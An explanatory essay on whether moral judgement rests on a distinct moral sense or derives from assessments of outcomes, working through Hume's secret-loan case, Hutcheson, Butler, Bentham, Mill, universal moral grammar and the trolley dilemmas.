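# Does moral judgement need its own moral sense, or can it be derived from assessments of outcomes?

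## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where judgements of right and wrong come from. One view is that a person who judges an act wrong has in some way estimated the good and harm it does. A rival view is that no such estimate is enough, and that the judgement needs a disposition to approve and disapprove which is moral from the start. The dispute took its modern shape in eighteenth-century Britain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014). The Earl of Shaftesbury and then Francis Hutcheson argued that people have a "moral sense". David Hume and Adam Smith sometimes used the phrase but tried to explain moral approval by more basic workings of the mind.

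### The secret loan

Suppose a woman borrows money from a rich miser and agrees to return it within a week. The miser insists on secrecy because he does not want anyone to know how rich he is. The week is now up, and her family badly needs the money. If she returns it, it will sit in a chest until the miser dies. No one else will ever learn whether she repaid him, so a default cannot weaken anyone else's trust in loans. The miser will be annoyed if she keeps the money, but that harm is small compared with the good it would do her family.

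Keeping the money seems to do more good than returning it. Yet most people would probably say that she must return it.

The case combines three examples from *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*: an ordinary loan due after a few days, a secret loan from a lender who conceals his riches, and a miser who can make no use of his property. Hume used them in a longer argument that the original motive for honesty cannot be a regard for honesty itself, because that would be circular. He guessed, without surveying anyone, that no moralist would say the duty to repay lapses when the loan is secret. A reader who thinks the borrower may keep the money has not misunderstood the case.

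An *outcome assessment* is an estimate of the good and harm that an action brings to those it affects. It can be rough and need not be put into words. A *welfare calculation* is an explicit outcome assessment that weighs and combines the well-being of everyone affected. In the case of the loan, the family's gain would outweigh the miser's annoyance, so a welfare calculation would favour keeping the money. If the judgement "she must repay" derives from outcomes at all, it therefore does so less directly.

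### Three things that "derived from outcomes" can mean

Someone who says that a moral judgement derives from outcome assessments may be making any of three claims. The claim about *origin* is that people acquired the judgement from such assessments. The claim about *production* is that the mind computes the judgement from them at the moment of judging. The claim about *justification* is that the judgement is correct because of them. How a child or a society acquired a rule is evidence about origin. Experiments that alter an act's outcomes and test whether people's verdicts change are evidence about production. Neither kind of evidence settles the claim about justification, which requires moral argument.

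The origin claim can be true when the production claim is false. Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property* describes how this might happen. People learn from experience that insecure possession ruins society, and they come to leave one another's goods alone, much as two rowers fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Parents notice that honest people are more useful to themselves and others, and teach honesty from infancy. A borrower raised this way repays the miser because keeping the money strikes her as base. Her rule came from assessments of outcomes, but she makes none herself. Hume thought this was usual, writing that people who pay their creditors "look not so far as the public interest". The origin claim also needs to specify who made the assessments, in this case her parents and earlier generations.

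A borrower who does calculate might believe, wrongly, that the miser has lost his fortune and will starve without the money. She weighs his hunger against her family's needs and concludes that she must repay. She reached her judgement by assessing outcomes, but the real outcomes do not support it, because the miser is still rich. Someone who thinks she must repay simply because she agreed to will accept her conclusion but reject her reason.

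Most defenders of outcome-based ethics have wanted assessments of outcomes to justify moral judgements without having to produce them. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that right acts are those that produce the most happiness overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* quotes all three denying that people must aim at overall happiness, or calculate it, every time they judge or act. The entry compares people to golfers, who don't calculate forces before a shot even though the laws of physics govern the ball's flight. Overall happiness can likewise be the *criterion* of a right act while people use rules, habits or intuitions as their *decision procedure*. The criterion may even give people a reason not to calculate, if those who do tend to get the sums wrong and do harm.

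The loan is a harder case than golf. If the criterion is applied to the single act, with the facts as described, repaying is wrong even though it flows from an excellent habit. Hume wrote that a good man who restores a great fortune to a miser acts justly, but "the public is a real sufferer". The benefit to everyone comes from the whole scheme of stable property, and Hume thought that people cannot keep the scheme and drop the bad instances. Anyone who wants outcomes to justify this repayment therefore has to apply the criterion to rules rather than to single acts. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that those who judge by outcomes should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. He adds that it can be problematic to do this while giving rules no place in the criterion.

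Knowing that a rule arose because it was useful does not settle the matter either. Repayment may have become a rule because it usually does good, but most of that good is missing in the case of the secret loan. The rule's usefulness would then explain where the borrower's judgement came from without showing whether it is correct in her case. In *Of Justice*, part of his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume claimed both that public utility is the sole origin of justice and that reflection on its benefits is the sole foundation of its merit. A reader can accept the first claim and dispute the second.

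Claims about the role of feeling divide similarly. A person may hold that feelings explain why people think it wrong to keep the money, without holding that feelings make it wrong or that feelings are how people know it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as logically independent views.

### What "irreducible" means

A *moral sense* is a specifically moral faculty that produces approval and disapproval and that other capacities do not explain. An *irreducible moral disposition* is a tendency to approve or disapprove that cannot be built out of non-moral capacities such as prediction, empathy and general learning. Irreducibility concerns what a disposition is built from, but writers on the subject often confuse it with four other properties that do not always occur with it.

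A disposition is *innate* if people have it without learning it. Molly Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) describes a fixed, reflex-like tendency, plausibly innate, to hold back from acting when something terrible seems about to follow. This tendency is not specific to moral situations. If it accounts for some of people's reluctance to push a man to his death, that part of the reluctance is innate but has no moral content. A feeling can also be deep without being innate. Hume thought that early teaching could make the sentiment of honour nearly as firm as the principles most essential to human nature. Calling something "natural" does not settle whether it is innate, because the word has more than one sense. Hume denied that justice is natural in the sense opposed to "artificial", but in the same paragraph he called it as natural as any virtue, in the sense of being inseparable from the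 species.

A response is *specifically moral* if it concerns right and wrong and not just liking and disliking. People dislike many things that they do not think wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who traces most moral judgements to quick flashes of positive or negative feeling. Hume's theory describes a response that is both specifically moral and reducible. He held that approval is a particular kind of pleasure, which a person feels only when she considers someone's character in general and apart from her own interest. He explained that pleasure by *sympathy*, which in his and Smith's usage means coming to share another person's feelings, rather than caring about that person. On this theory, an onlooker's disapproval of a defaulting borrower is specifically moral, although its ingredients are not moral.

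Some theories of irreducible moral knowledge leave out *emotion*. Intuitionists, for example, hold that people can know moral truths by intuition. A woman who sees that a loan must be repaid as calmly as she sees that seven is more than five might have an irreducible moral disposition with no feeling in it. Emotion that involves no moral faculty is more common, such as rage at a computer that will not start.

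*Automatic* judgements arrive quickly and without effort, but their speed is no evidence that they are irreducible, because ordinary learning can produce them. Crockett explains how *model-free learning* can do this. It stores a value for an action based on its past results, without predicting what the action will cause this time, whereas *model-based learning* predicts the consequences and values the action by them. If a child's pushing leads to tears and punishment, pushing acquires a bad value that later comes to mind at once. Unlike a fixed reflex, that value can be retrained by further experience. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has settled debts for thirty years may answer "repay" before anyone has finished describing the miser.

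### Consequentialism and deontology

*Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, whether those of the act itself or those of something related to it, such as a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classic utilitarian version, in which an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any alternative open to the agent, with pleasure the only good and pain the only bad. On this view, the borrower's agreement matters only through the distress or distrust that breaking it would cause, most of which is avoided because the loan is secret. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected in 1930 that classic utilitarianism implies that one ought to break a promise even if doing so would create only slightly more happiness than keeping it. Some consequentialists reply by counting more things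 as bad. If false belief is bad in itself, a borrower's default has a bad consequence even if it causes no pain, because it makes false a belief that she gave the miser. Consequentialism is a theory of justification, unlike *cost–benefit reasoning*, which is choosing by comparing the salient consequences of the options, whatever moral theory the chooser holds.

*Deontology* is the family of views that judge choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about. On the most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are wrong however good their effects, and a choice is right if it conforms to a moral norm. The agent must obey the norm, not maximise obedience to it. If a strict norm covers loans, the borrower may not default even if her default would stop five other people from defaulting. Many deontologists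 add that some duties belong to particular people. The borrower has a reason to pay the miser because she made the promise, and a neighbour who promised nothing does not share that reason. Deontology also concerns what makes judgements correct, and it does not require a moral sense, because a deontologist can allow that people learn their duties by ordinary means. Hutcheson believed in a moral sense but thought that what it approves above all is a calm desire for the happiness of others.

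### The switch and footbridge dilemmas

In the *switch dilemma*, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In an earlier version by the philosopher Philippa Foot, the driver makes the choice. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander, because a driver who does nothing runs the five down himself, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. Thomson still thought it permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81 per cent of participants chose to turn the trolley.

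In the *footbridge dilemma* the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley is to shove him into its path, which will kill him and save the five. The numbers of dead and saved are the same as at the switch, but the man's death is now the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the bystander has to use force on him directly. Thomson reported that everybody she asked thought the shove impermissible. She explained that toppling a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's right. Awad and colleagues found far less agreement, with a country-level average of 51 per cent in favour of pushing. They asked what the man at the scene *should* do, whereas Thomson asked what he *may* do. They also estimated that a third of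 their volunteers were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people in general think. The order of the two cases is much more reliable. Participants in all 42 countries endorsed the sacrifice more often at the switch than on the footbridge, and *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, cites a separate study with the same result in all 45 countries it covered.

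### The three positions

Defenders of a distinct moral sense hold that people approve and disapprove through a specifically moral faculty, which their other capacities do not explain. Defenders of derivation from welfare hold that moral judgements come from assessments of how well or badly an act leaves those it affects. They differ over whether this means that such assessments are the origin of moral judgements, produce them or justify them. Defenders of construction from sympathy and general learning hold that moral approval is a distinctive response that people build from non-moral materials, chiefly sharing other people's feelings and the habits and rules they learn from experience and teaching.

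## The case for a distinct moral sense

Shaftesbury held that people like and dislike *affections*, the eighteenth-century word for feelings, desires and motives. A man who watches a neighbour search for a lost child may hope that she finds it and also like her kindness, and he can go on liking her kindness even if the child stays lost. Hutcheson developed this idea into a theory. He reported in his preface (put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, 2011) that Shaftesbury's moral sense had offended some moralists, who were used to tracing all approval to self-interest and suspected that a moral sense meant a return to innate ideas. Hutcheson replied that it involves no inborn knowledge and is a readiness to be pleased, just as someone who knows no mathematics can take pleasure in harmony.

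### Hutcheson's argument by elimination

In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson argued for a moral sense by ruling out other sources of approval, mainly self-interest. If people approved only of what benefits them, he wrote, they would feel much the same about a fruitful field as about a generous friend, since both are useful. They would take an assault by a neighbour as calmly as an equal injury from a falling beam. They would also feel the same about two men who did them the same service, one out of love and the other for his own advantage. People respond differently within each pair even though the benefit or harm is equal, so something else must account for the response.

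Hutcheson rejected two attempts to explain admiration for virtue by self-interest. The first is that people admire distant heroes because they imagine how such a person would have helped them. Hutcheson answered that, if so, they should imagine themselves on the winning side and admire the successful tyrant. The second is that virtuous acts benefit society and everyone eventually receives a small share of the benefit. Hutcheson replied that a traveller who digs up an old Greek treasure gains far more from the miser who buried it than from any ancient patriot, so on this theory the traveller should consider the miser a great hero.

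Hutcheson's point about bribes is stronger, because the person and the act stay the same and only the advantage changes. A reward may get a man to wrong an orphan, but it will not make him approve of doing so, just as a doctor's advice may get a patient to swallow a nauseous potion without making it taste better. Hutcheson admitted that people who switch parties for gain often become satisfied with themselves, but he thought they did so by gradually adopting the new party's moral principles, never by pointing to what they had gained.

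These cases are strong evidence against the view that approval comes from self-interest, but they are compatible with the view that it comes from an impartial estimate of everyone's good. Hutcheson agreed that the actions people approve of generally promote the good of mankind. He asked why that good should matter to someone who will get no share of it.

In his *Illustrations* of 1728, Hutcheson considered whether reason can show that the general good matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he held that reason finds the means to an end, while only a desire or instinct can supply the end. In the encyclopedia's example, people care about a disaster a thousand miles away only because they already wish strangers no harm. Reasons that justify an action work similarly. "It helped many people" counts in its favour only for someone disposed to approve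 of helping. The argument depends on a narrow view of reason, however. An intuitionist can reply that a person uses her reason when she sees that the general good is worth promoting.

Hutcheson also stressed that approval is involuntary. Although approving of things is pleasant, nobody can decide to admire eating a bunch of grapes as a virtuous act. He defined a sense as a settled tendency of the mind to receive some idea when an object is present, whether or not the person wants to. Approval fits this definition, so he called the power of approving a moral sense.

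The definition does not require an organ like the eye, and Rafe McGregor, in *Making Sense of Moral Perception*, argues that this matters little. Balance passes the usual tests for a sense although it is not one of the traditional five, and few philosophers object to counting the awareness of one's own limbs as a sense, although it detects nothing outside the body. McGregor takes the moral sense to be a faculty for judging benevolence, and he draws on Darwin to explain how it might have evolved. But a definition this loose also fits responses that people have plainly learned. For example, people have to learn the words of their own language, yet a word they know brings its meaning to mind whether they like it or not.

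Hutcheson therefore needed a separate argument against learning as the source of moral judgement. He wrote that custom and education give people no new ideas. They can show someone an advantage she had overlooked, but they cannot make an action seem odious to her apart from any advantage. His argument depends heavily on this premise, and he did little to support it. Arguing by elimination also works only if the list of possible explanations is complete, and Hume later proposed another, sympathy, which is neither self-interest nor reasoning.

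Hutcheson tried to explain why customs differ so much if everyone has the same moral sense. He thought that people share the sense but disagree about what does good. Nations that killed their old people, he argued, believed they were sparing them the miseries of age or relieving the community of a burden. He also noted that robbers who cheat everyone else divide the loot fairly among themselves. He found incest harder to explain, because Christians abhorred it at first sight while the Persian Magi, he had read, married their mothers. He answered that those who abhor it believe it offends God, to whom they owe gratitude. Each explanation is somewhat plausible, but together they make the theory difficult to test, because a defender can attribute almost any custom to a mistaken idea of someone's good.

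### The moral sense and the arithmetic

Hutcheson accepted that moral judgement can involve calculation. When people compare possible actions, he wrote, their moral sense leads them to rank each one by how much happiness it is likely to bring and to how many people. He concluded that "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He added that the dignity or moral importance of the people affected could make up for smaller numbers.

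For judging the person who acts, he gave a formula:

M = B × A

Hutcheson calculates a person's benevolence (B) by dividing the public good she produces (M) by her ability to do good (A), so B = M / A. Suppose that a rich merchant does 10 units of good when she could have done 20, while a poor labourer does 4 units, which is all he can do. Her benevolence is 10 / 20 = 0.5 and his is 4 / 4 = 1, so he is more virtuous although she has done more good. His score is also the highest possible, because nobody can do more good than she is able to. In Hutcheson's words, the ratio "can never surmount Unity".

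Hutcheson corrected the figure for self-interest. If the merchant did 4 of her 10 units of good only because they would help her business, those 4 are subtracted, and her benevolence falls to (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3. When doing good goes against the giver's interest, the advantage she gave up is added instead. Someone with an ability of 10 who does 4 units of good and gives up an advantage worth 3 to do it scores (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7. Benefits that the giver did not intend and hardships that she did not foresee do not affect the score. No one has a scale for measuring benevolence. Wolfgang Leidhold, who edited the *Inquiry*, notes that Hutcheson cut the algebra from the fourth edition because it had "appear'd useless" and some readers disliked it.

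A person could correctly calculate that the labourer scores 1 and the merchant 0.5, yet think no better of the labourer. In Hutcheson's theory, people admire the labourer because they have a sense that makes benevolence pleasing to contemplate. He wrote that the senses by which people enjoy food or music could make them want good things for themselves, but could never make them approve of an action because it makes someone else happy.

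The moral sense also determines what the calculation should measure. A good harvest produces public good, but nobody thinks the field is virtuous. A man who causes a catastrophe by pure accident may do as much damage as a murderer, but people judge the two very differently. Hutcheson thought that people admire the benevolence behind an action more than the amount of good it produces, which he could not have learned from arithmetic. He therefore divided the good by the agent's ability.

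Hutcheson agreed with much of what people who derive moral judgement from welfare believe. He thought that nearly every moral judgement involves some estimate of good and harm, but he denied that the estimate could produce approval on its own. Some critics have called his explanation circular. Joseph Butler, who also believed in a moral faculty, thought that theories like Hutcheson's gave benevolence too large a place.

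### Butler on falsehood and injustice

Butler, an Anglican clergyman, published his short dissertation *Of the Nature of Virtue* with his *Analogy of Religion* in 1736, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*. He was willing to call the moral faculty conscience, moral reason or moral sense, and he suspected that it involved both the understanding and the heart. He was much firmer about what people approve and disapprove of when they use it. He warned that the words of some writers "of great and distinguished merit" might lead careless readers to think that virtue consists only in aiming at happiness. He did not name them, but the description fits Hutcheson.

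Butler argued that benevolence is not the whole of virtue. If it were, people would judge a character only by how much benevolence it contained, and would condemn injustice only when they expected it to cause more misery than happiness. He gave two cases in which they judge differently. In the first, two men compete for something that would benefit them equally. A stranger who interferes on behalf of one of them is merely a busybody, but someone who does so to help a friend or benefactor acts well, even leaving aside any good that comes of encouraging gratitude. In the second, a man uses fraud or force to take what someone has earned and gives it to a third person, whose pleasure exactly makes up for the owner's lost enjoyment and vexation. Butler thought the act "would surely be vicious" even if nothing bad followed.

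Butler made a related point about punishment. Suppose a man catches the plague through some innocent action, and others leave him to die so that the infection won't spread. This might be best for society, but no one would say he deserved it. People do think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so Butler concluded that a judgement about what someone deserves cannot be a judgement about what is good for society.

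The case of the stolen earnings resembles the secret loan, but it proves less than the loan requires. When gain and loss are exactly equal, a welfare calculation favours neither side, so disapproval shows only that something besides welfare affects the judgement. In the loan, the family gains more than the miser loses, so the condemnation has to outweigh a net gain in welfare. Butler did not construct such a case, but he believed they exist. He wrote that some of the worst injustices, including murder and persecution, may not seem likely to produce more misery than happiness, and may sometimes seem likely to do the opposite. On his view, the borrower's default is wrong because it is false and unjust, however large the net gain.

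Hutcheson would have found the loan harder to judge. He held that an action is good if its good effects outweigh the bad, which favours the family. But he also thought that people should usually obey a generally useful law even when breaking it would do some good, because too many exceptions would invite mistakes. He thought someone might innocently break such a law in a very important case if she patiently accepted the penalty. A secret defaulter escapes the penalty, so she could not easily use this excuse.

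Butler denied that people judge injustice to be wrong by estimating its effects on happiness, but he allowed that happiness might explain why God gave them the tendency to judge this way. He wrote that God may care about nothing except happiness, and may have made people condemn injustice for its own sake because he foresaw that such people would be happier than purely benevolent ones. Butler thought people should still follow the nature they have, partly because they are poor judges of distant consequences.

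The argument relies on readers agreeing about the cases and being able to set consequences aside when told there are none. Someone who has seen many harmful thefts may still react to a harmless one as if it did harm. Butler's cases also do not show whether people learned their disapproval.

### Universal moral grammar

Hutcheson observed that as soon as children understand stories, they side with the kind characters and detest the cruel ones, although nobody has explained to them how kindness serves the universal good. He took this as evidence that the response does not come from teaching. The evidence is weaker than he supposed, because an adult who tells a story usually lets the child know whom to like, and by that age the child has had years of praise and scolding. Psychologists have since tested infants who cannot yet follow a story.

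A modern argument, modelled on one from linguistics, uses the same comparison between what children judge and what they have learned. Noam Chomsky proposed that children acquire language so reliably because they are born with a faculty for it, which limits the grammars they will consider. For example, the faculty allows prepositions to come before or after nouns, and a child learns which order her language uses from what she hears. *Universal moral grammar* is the proposal, associated with John Mikhail, that people acquire morality in a similar way. Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser have also defended the analogy with language.

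Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, rejects the proposal but carefully explains what it would take to establish it. For Prinz, a trait is innate if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it, so even a learned trait can be innate. A starling has to learn its songs from other birds, but it does so with a mechanism that evolved for learning songs. Pigeons can learn to play a toy piano, but they use a general ability to learn from rewards. If morality is like the starling's song, people could learn all their particular moral rules and still have an irreducible moral disposition, whereas they need no such disposition if it is like the pigeons' piano playing.

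Defenders of universal moral grammar use an argument from the *poverty of the stimulus* to decide between these possibilities. It begins with a rule that children follow by a certain age. Their experience by then fits many other rules, and general learning could not have picked out this one, so they must have started with something that narrowed the choice. If the rule is a moral one and whatever narrowed the choice is specific to morality, then children have a moral faculty.

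Prinz credits Dwyer with a version of the argument based on the difference between moral and conventional rules. Kicking a stranger is a serious offence. It is wrong because it hurts, and it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. Wearing pyjamas to the office is a minor matter that hurts no one and would be fine if the boss allowed it. Children begin to treat the two kinds of rule differently between the ages of two and three, though parents punish breaches of both and do not explain the distinction. Parenting styles vary a great deal, yet children all over the world seem to reach the same understanding. Dwyer concludes that the capacity for this understanding is innate.

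### The reply from general learning

Prinz calls this the kind of argument that believers in an innate morality should be making, but he thinks that children get much more evidence than it assumes. Parents act on the distinction, even if they may not state it. He cites research finding that they tend to respond to moral offences with displays of power and talk of people's rights, and to breaches of convention with reasoning and talk of social order. Nucci and Weber observed the difference among parents of three-year-olds, and a review by Grusec and Goodnow reports similar patterns in Japan and India. Children also learn the distinction from other children, who laugh at a child who wears pyjamas to school but get angry at one who starts fights.

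Prinz also describes a party where four children of about eighteen months showed no remorse when they hurt one another. Their parents responded with anger, time in the corner and a demand for an apology, but did not get angry about bad manners. Prinz offers this only as an anecdote. The published studies are better evidence, but they show only that children have access to such lessons by the age of three. Dwyer's children already distinguish the two kinds of offence between the ages of two and three, so Prinz has to presume that their parents were treating them differently before then.

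A defender of universal moral grammar might grant all this and ask how children judge acts they have no experience of. A toddler may learn from experience not to bully, but she has no experience of axe murder or embezzlement. Prinz answers that adults explicitly tell children not to harm others, and that children can easily apply this rule to new cases. He predicts that children will do badly at guessing adult views where there is no such simple rule, as with sexual conduct or respect for rank. He gives no data for this prediction, but it could be used to test the two theories against each other. He also challenges his opponents to find a moral inference that children make without enough instruction, and says he knows of none.

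Other accounts of general learning can explain part of the mechanism. Through model-free learning, as Crockett describes it, a child could come to attach a negative value to hitting after it has led to a few angry scenes. But that value applies only to actions like those the child has already tried, so it would not extend to embezzlement. An account of this kind still needs the spoken rule, or some other way of recognising that stealing from a company is a form of harm.

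Prinz also doubts the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Taking the last biscuit without offering to share is morally wrong but trivial, while going to work naked is serious but conventional. Some Jews treat their dietary laws as moral, yet hold that these laws depend on authority and bind them only because God commanded them. If Prinz is right, children may be learning several overlapping differences between rules, and there may be no single distinction for an innate faculty to supply.

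Worldwide agreement would not settle the question either, because people everywhere face similar problems. Most cultures have fire, clothing and weapons, which nobody thinks are innate. Prinz doubts that people agree even about harm. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from another village. Every society forbids some harm, but Prinz thinks that societies need such rules to hold together and would invent them without a moral faculty. Hutcheson would have looked for a mistaken idea of the public good behind the headhunting, whereas Prinz treats such customs as evidence that people can learn to approve of almost anything.

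Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people have a specialised ability to catch cheats. They gave participants a rule and asked whom they would need to check to see whether it held. With "if a woman eats salad, then she drinks diet soda", most people remember to check the salad eaters but forget the women who are not drinking diet soda. With "if you watch TV, your room has to be clean", they see at once that they should check the people with dirty rooms. Prinz points out that the comparison is unfair, because the salad rule describes a regularity, while the television rule gives an order. People do equally well with prudential rules that have nothing to do with cheating, such as "if you keep your guns in the house, then unload them". Prinz infers that people have a general ability to reason about rules.

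Prinz agrees with Hutcheson that moral judgements rest on feelings of approval and blame, and he accepts that every known culture has rules backed by such feelings. But he thinks people build those feelings out of ordinary emotions, largely because parents everywhere punish children and so teach them to feel bad about certain acts. He also admits that someone might still find a good argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

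The trolley dilemmas seem more likely than the rule about kicking strangers to reveal a moral rule that people don't learn from experience. "Do not harm others" applies equally to the man on the side track and the man on the footbridge, so it cannot explain why people in all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied were more willing to sacrifice the man on the side track. Few parents teach their children that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. But the participants had had years to learn that shoving people is wrong. To support universal moral grammar, researchers would need to find the same pattern in young children and show that the children could not have learned it from experience.

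## The case for deriving moral judgement from welfare

Jeremy Bentham's claim about utility concerned how moral judgements are justified, not where they come from. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he imagined a reader asking whether people ever get their notions of right and wrong from anything except utility, by which he meant a thing's tendency to produce happiness or prevent unhappiness. He replied: "I do not know: I do not care." He cared far more about whether a person could properly justify a moral sentiment to the community on some other ground than about whether it could have another origin, or whether the person could go on justifying it to himself on another ground after reflection. If researchers found a moral rule that young children follow without having learned it, Bentham would have thought that this settled very little.

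### Bentham's charge

Bentham complained that moralists invent impressive names for their own likes and dislikes. One man says he has a thing made on purpose to tell him right from wrong, which he calls a moral sense. When asked why an act is wrong, he answers "because my moral sense tells me it is". Another appeals to common sense, which he says all mankind possess, and then ignores everyone whose sense differs from his own. Others invoke the law of nature or an eternal rule of right. Bentham thought they were all offering their own approval as the reason for approving.

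In his chapter *Of Principles Adverse to That of Utility*, Bentham argued that people expect a principle to point to something outside their feelings that can guide those feelings. A man who consults only his feelings has no way to correct them, and if he makes laws, his rule will be to "punish as you hate". Bentham admitted that such a man will often be right, because people tend to hate what hurts them. But Bentham thought the man would be too harsh about differences of taste and opinion, and too lenient about harms that are hard to see. For example, someone may suffer from a new tax without realising that the government needed it because his neighbour evaded the old one.

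Bentham also argued that people who treat their own sentiments as a sufficient guide face a dilemma. They are despots if they make those sentiments the standard for everyone else. If they instead let each person's sentiments be the standard for that person, there are as many standards of right as there are people, and two people who feel differently about an act have nothing more to say to each other.

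This is a good objection to someone who can only report that an act feels wrong. It is weaker against Hutcheson, who ranked actions by the happiness they were likely to bring and used the moral sense to explain why people care about the ranking. It also fails against someone who says that the borrower must repay the miser because she agreed to. Her agreement is a fact that other people can check, not a feeling of the person who cites it. Bentham would have asked why an agreement matters when keeping it does no good, but his opponent can ask him why happiness matters. Bentham conceded that he had no proof, since whatever people use to prove everything else "cannot itself be proved".

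### How to measure pleasures and pains

Bentham defined the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests, and he described how to calculate it using seven factors. The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, Bentham also considered whether its pleasures would lead to more pleasures (which he called *fecundity*) and whether they would not lead to pains (*purity*). The seventh factor is *extent*, the number of people affected.

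For each person affected, Bentham adds up the pleasures that the act produces, both at first and later, and subtracts the pains. He then adds these balances together.

In the case of the secret loan, suppose that the borrower has two children and that keeping the money is worth 8 units of pleasure to each member of the family. The borrower later feels guilty, which costs her 3. The miser is annoyed, which costs him 5, and he broods about it afterwards, which costs him another 2. These figures are invented, but they show how the procedure works:

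(8 − 3) + 8 + 8 − (5 + 2) = 14

On balance, keeping the money is better, but the total falls if the secret might get out. If exposure would do 100 units of harm by making people afraid to lend, a one-in-ten chance of it takes 10 units off the total and leaves 4. A one-in-five chance takes off 20 and leaves −6, so repaying is better.

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham suggested that people keep this procedure in view without always carrying it out, and he thought their judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it. He also denied that it was new, since people already value an estate in land by how long they will have it, how sure they are to get it and how soon.

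### Mill on conscience

Bentham's procedure does not explain why most people feel that the borrower must repay. Mill explained this in *Utilitarianism* (1863) without a moral sense, describing conscience as a pain people feel when they violate what they take to be their duty. In a well-brought-up person, this pain can be so strong that some acts seem impossible. Mill thought it was mixed with sympathy, love, fear, religious feeling, memories of childhood and the wish to be respected. In his view, this complexity made moral obligation seem mysterious and led people to believe that it could attach only to the things they already felt bound to do.

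Mill believed that people acquire their moral feelings, but that these feelings are still natural, just as speaking, building cities and farming are natural although people have to learn them. His argument, he thought, did not depend on moral feelings being acquired. If some moral feeling turned out to be innate, he saw no reason why it should not be a regard for other people's pleasures and pains, in which case believers in moral intuition would agree with the utilitarians.

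Mill admitted that, on his account, early impressions and social pressure can train people to feel almost anything as a duty, however absurd or harmful. A strong feeling that the borrower must repay is then poor evidence that she must, but a strong feeling that she ought to maximise happiness would be no better, since the same training could produce it.

Mill thought that one of the two feelings would outlast the other. He argued that an association implanted by upbringing tends to dissolve when educated people examine it, unless it fits something in their nature. He thought that concern for the general happiness would survive because people want to be in unity with one another. Even if he was right about which feelings will last, that would not show that those feelings are correct.

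### Mill on justice

The final chapter of *Utilitarianism* deals with justice, which Mill recognised as one of the main obstacles to his theory. People feel differently about injustice than about mere inefficiency. They call it unjust to take what belongs to someone by law or by moral right, to give people what they do not deserve, to break faith or to show favouritism. Mill looked for what these cases have in common and concluded that in each one someone has done a wrong and a particular person has suffered it.

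Mill tried to explain the sense of injustice in terms of simpler feelings. He thought that all animals try to hurt those who hurt them or their young. Humans can sympathise with a much wider circle and are intelligent enough to see that a threat to society threatens them too, so they come to resent harm to people in general. Mill wrote that the desire to retaliate is not moral in itself, but becomes moral when people resent only injuries that society has an interest in preventing.

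Mill explained rights in the same way. He held that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect because of general utility. The utility at stake is security, which nobody can do without. Mill thought people feel so strongly about security that its difference in degree from other interests comes to seem a difference in kind. "You must not cheat him" therefore sounds different from "it would be better not to cheat him", though both rest on human well-being.

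This plausibly explains why the miser's claim feels so strong. It justifies that claim less convincingly in the particular case, because the miser's security is hardly at stake.

Mill also argued that justice needs utility because the maxims of justice conflict. One of his examples is whether a co-operative should pay its more talented workers more. One side says that people who do their best deserve equal pay, and that the talented already have enough advantages. The other says that the talented contribute more and so have a claim to a larger share. Mill thought that each side was unanswerable on its own terms and that "social utility alone can decide the preference". His argument shows that justice needs some way to settle such conflicts. To establish that it must be utility, he would also have had to show that utility can settle the question of pay.

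### Why nobody has to calculate on the spot

Butler pointed out that people condemn fraud even when the cheat's gain equals the victim's loss. A utilitarian can accept this and explain it by the rules and habits people have learned.

Critics of Mill objected that people don't have time before acting to work out how an action will affect general happiness. Mill replied that there had been plenty of time, the whole past of the human species. A sailor does not have to calculate the positions of the stars at sea, because he carries an almanac in which someone has already done the calculations. Similarly, a man tempted to steal does not have to discover for himself that theft causes misery. Mill added that people can improve the rules they inherit.

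The explanation fits Butler's example of fraud well. Someone who felt no aversion to fraud when the gains seemed to balance the losses would often misjudge the balance, usually in her own favour, so it is better if she recoils from all fraud. In Butler's example, avoiding the fraud loses no welfare overall, because the gain and the loss are equal.

Butler also observed that people think better of a man who takes sides to help a friend than of one who does so for a stranger. Sidgwick answered such cases in *Methods of Ethics* by holding that people who aim at everyone's good should still concern themselves mainly with a limited number of others, generally those closest to them. On this view, loyalty to friends is an efficient way to distribute care.

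Sidgwick differed from Butler most sharply about promises. He reported that when he reflected on "I ought to keep my promises", he did not find it self-evident. It might be true, but it seemed to him to need a justification. If he was right, utilitarians may look for that justification in the good that promise-keeping does. Butler would have said that Sidgwick had overlooked something most people can see.

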